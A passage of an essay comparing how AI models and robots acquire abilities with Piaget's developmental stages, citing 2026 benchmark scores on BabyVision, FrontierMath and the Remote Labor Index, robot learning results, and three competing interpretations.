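There seem to be no published results on CoreCognition or the conservation videos for late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best evidence of recent change comes from another test, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which has 388 visual puzzles that require little language, such as matching an object to its shadow or following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a smaller pilot it scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists several other models' scores.

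By August, Qwen, the AI group at Alibaba, was reporting much higher figures for its own models. Some of these were obtained with "CI", presumably a code interpreter, which lets a model run programs on the picture. NVIDIA lists a similar result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Reported | Model | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 14.2% | – |
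| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | – |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B each have 27 billion weights, yet the newer one scored more than twice as high, which suggests that the weakness was largely due to training. It also makes sense that code helped. Chen and colleagues point out that people solve many of these puzzles by drawing on the picture, for instance by tracing a path, and find the solution awkward to describe in words. A program can also mark or enlarge parts of an image.

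Part of the gain may come from training on this kind of puzzle. The puzzles have been public since January, and Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 for training, so developers know what to target. Such training may not improve a model's vision in general. Testing the new models on the conservation videos could show whether it has.

The clearest example of late abilities without early ones is in the same table from Qwen, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 12.6% on BabyVision.

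### Abstract reasoning without an infancy

The most capable models of late 2026 are extremely good at the kind of reasoning that Piaget placed last. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

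Advanced mathematics depends on reasoning from suppositions. A proof by contradiction, for example, starts from a false supposition and derives a contradiction. A system that can reason from suppositions at research level has the central ability of the formal operational stage, at least in mathematics.

AI agents have improved quickly at practical work, from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). Many of the projects involve visual work such as animation and 3D modelling, so weak spatial perception could be one reason for the remaining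 failures, though the overall score can't confirm this.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Moving about in the world might require a sensorimotor stage, even if mathematics doesn't. The main alternative to developmental robotics is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. This roughly reverses Piaget's order, since the network can handle language before it can move a robot's arm.

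In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described one such model, π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Its training included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. The model performed better as the number of homes in its training data rose. With about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a robot trained in the test home itself.

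The company's next step, π*0.6 (November 2025), added practice. The robot attempted jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry, and learned from its own results and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate at which it finished them and roughly halved its failures. Learning through practice is consistent with Piaget's emphasis on action, but the training did not follow a sequence of stages.

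By comparison, the iCub at Aberystwyth reached slowly and got no further than stacking objects. Anyone who wants a robot to clean a kitchen today has little reason to make it develop in stages from infancy, as a child does.

The developmental approach may still need less experience. The iCub's session lasted less than four hours. In November 2025 the company Generalist said it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. A child is awake for roughly 8,000 hours in her first two years. These comparisons are loose, because the iCub had a lot built in and learned far less. A fair test would train two copies of one robot for the same number of hours, one with stages and one without, but no such test seems to exist at this scale.

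Models are also getting better at understanding physical scenes, though more slowly. ERQA is a set of questions a robot might need to answer, such as which way a gripper should move. Qwen reported in August 2026 that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.5%, three points more than Qwen3.6-27B. The gain on BabyVision was much larger, which supports the suspicion that part of it came from practice on similar puzzles.

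### Three readings

One interpretation is that children learn about objects first because of their bodies and brains, and that a machine can start elsewhere. Li and colleagues considered this objection to their own work and answered that core knowledge also appears in other animals, so it may reflect principles that any intelligent system will need. If so, machines should end up with it too, whatever order they learn in.

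A second reading is that models inherit the results of human development through their training text. The people who wrote that text began learning about objects, quantities and other minds in infancy, and their understanding shaped what they wrote. Robots trained on demonstrations inherit adult skill in a similar way.

The third is that the gaps reveal a missing foundation. Li and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest teaching models core knowledge before their main training. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey with no measurements of its own, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that good test results should not be confused with cognition, because current systems lack lasting memory, stable beliefs and a firm connection to their surroundings. They propose an architecture with designed parts for memory, reasoning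 and self-monitoring, which is close to what Serov rejects. Someone can therefore believe that a foundation is missing without accepting Piaget's stages.

The three readings make different predictions:

| Reading | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Order is optional | Late abilities can appear without early ones | Confirmed for mathematics and science questions |
| Order is optional | Early abilities can be added afterwards | Partly confirmed by robots and by the BabyVision scores |
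| Inheritance | Models will give the usual answer when a picture shows an exception | Confirmed by the conservation videos and the altered twins |
| Inheritance | Models will be worst at what people seldom put into words | Fits line-tracing puzzles, but nobody has tested it directly |
| Missing foundation | Early gaps will persist as models grow | Held for models up to 2025; in doubt since |
| Missing foundation | Abstract reasoning will hit a ceiling | Contradicted in mathematics |
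| Missing foundation | Repairing early abilities will improve later ones | Not tested |

The inheritance reading fits best because it explains both the models' strengths and the strange pattern of their errors. It is also compatible with a weaker form of the missing-foundation view. A model that relies on what people usually write may do very well in mathematics, where the text contains everything that matters, and still make mistakes in a kitchen, where the text may not mention that someone has just topped up a glass.

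It doesn't refute one part of Serov's claim. These models could skip the sensorimotor stage because they learned from text written by people who had gone through it, so their success doesn't show that a machine could reach abstract thought with neither an infancy nor human text. The curiosity-driven robots that learned without human text or demonstrations come closest to testing this, and the most advanced of them got as far as pushing a ball with a toy crane.
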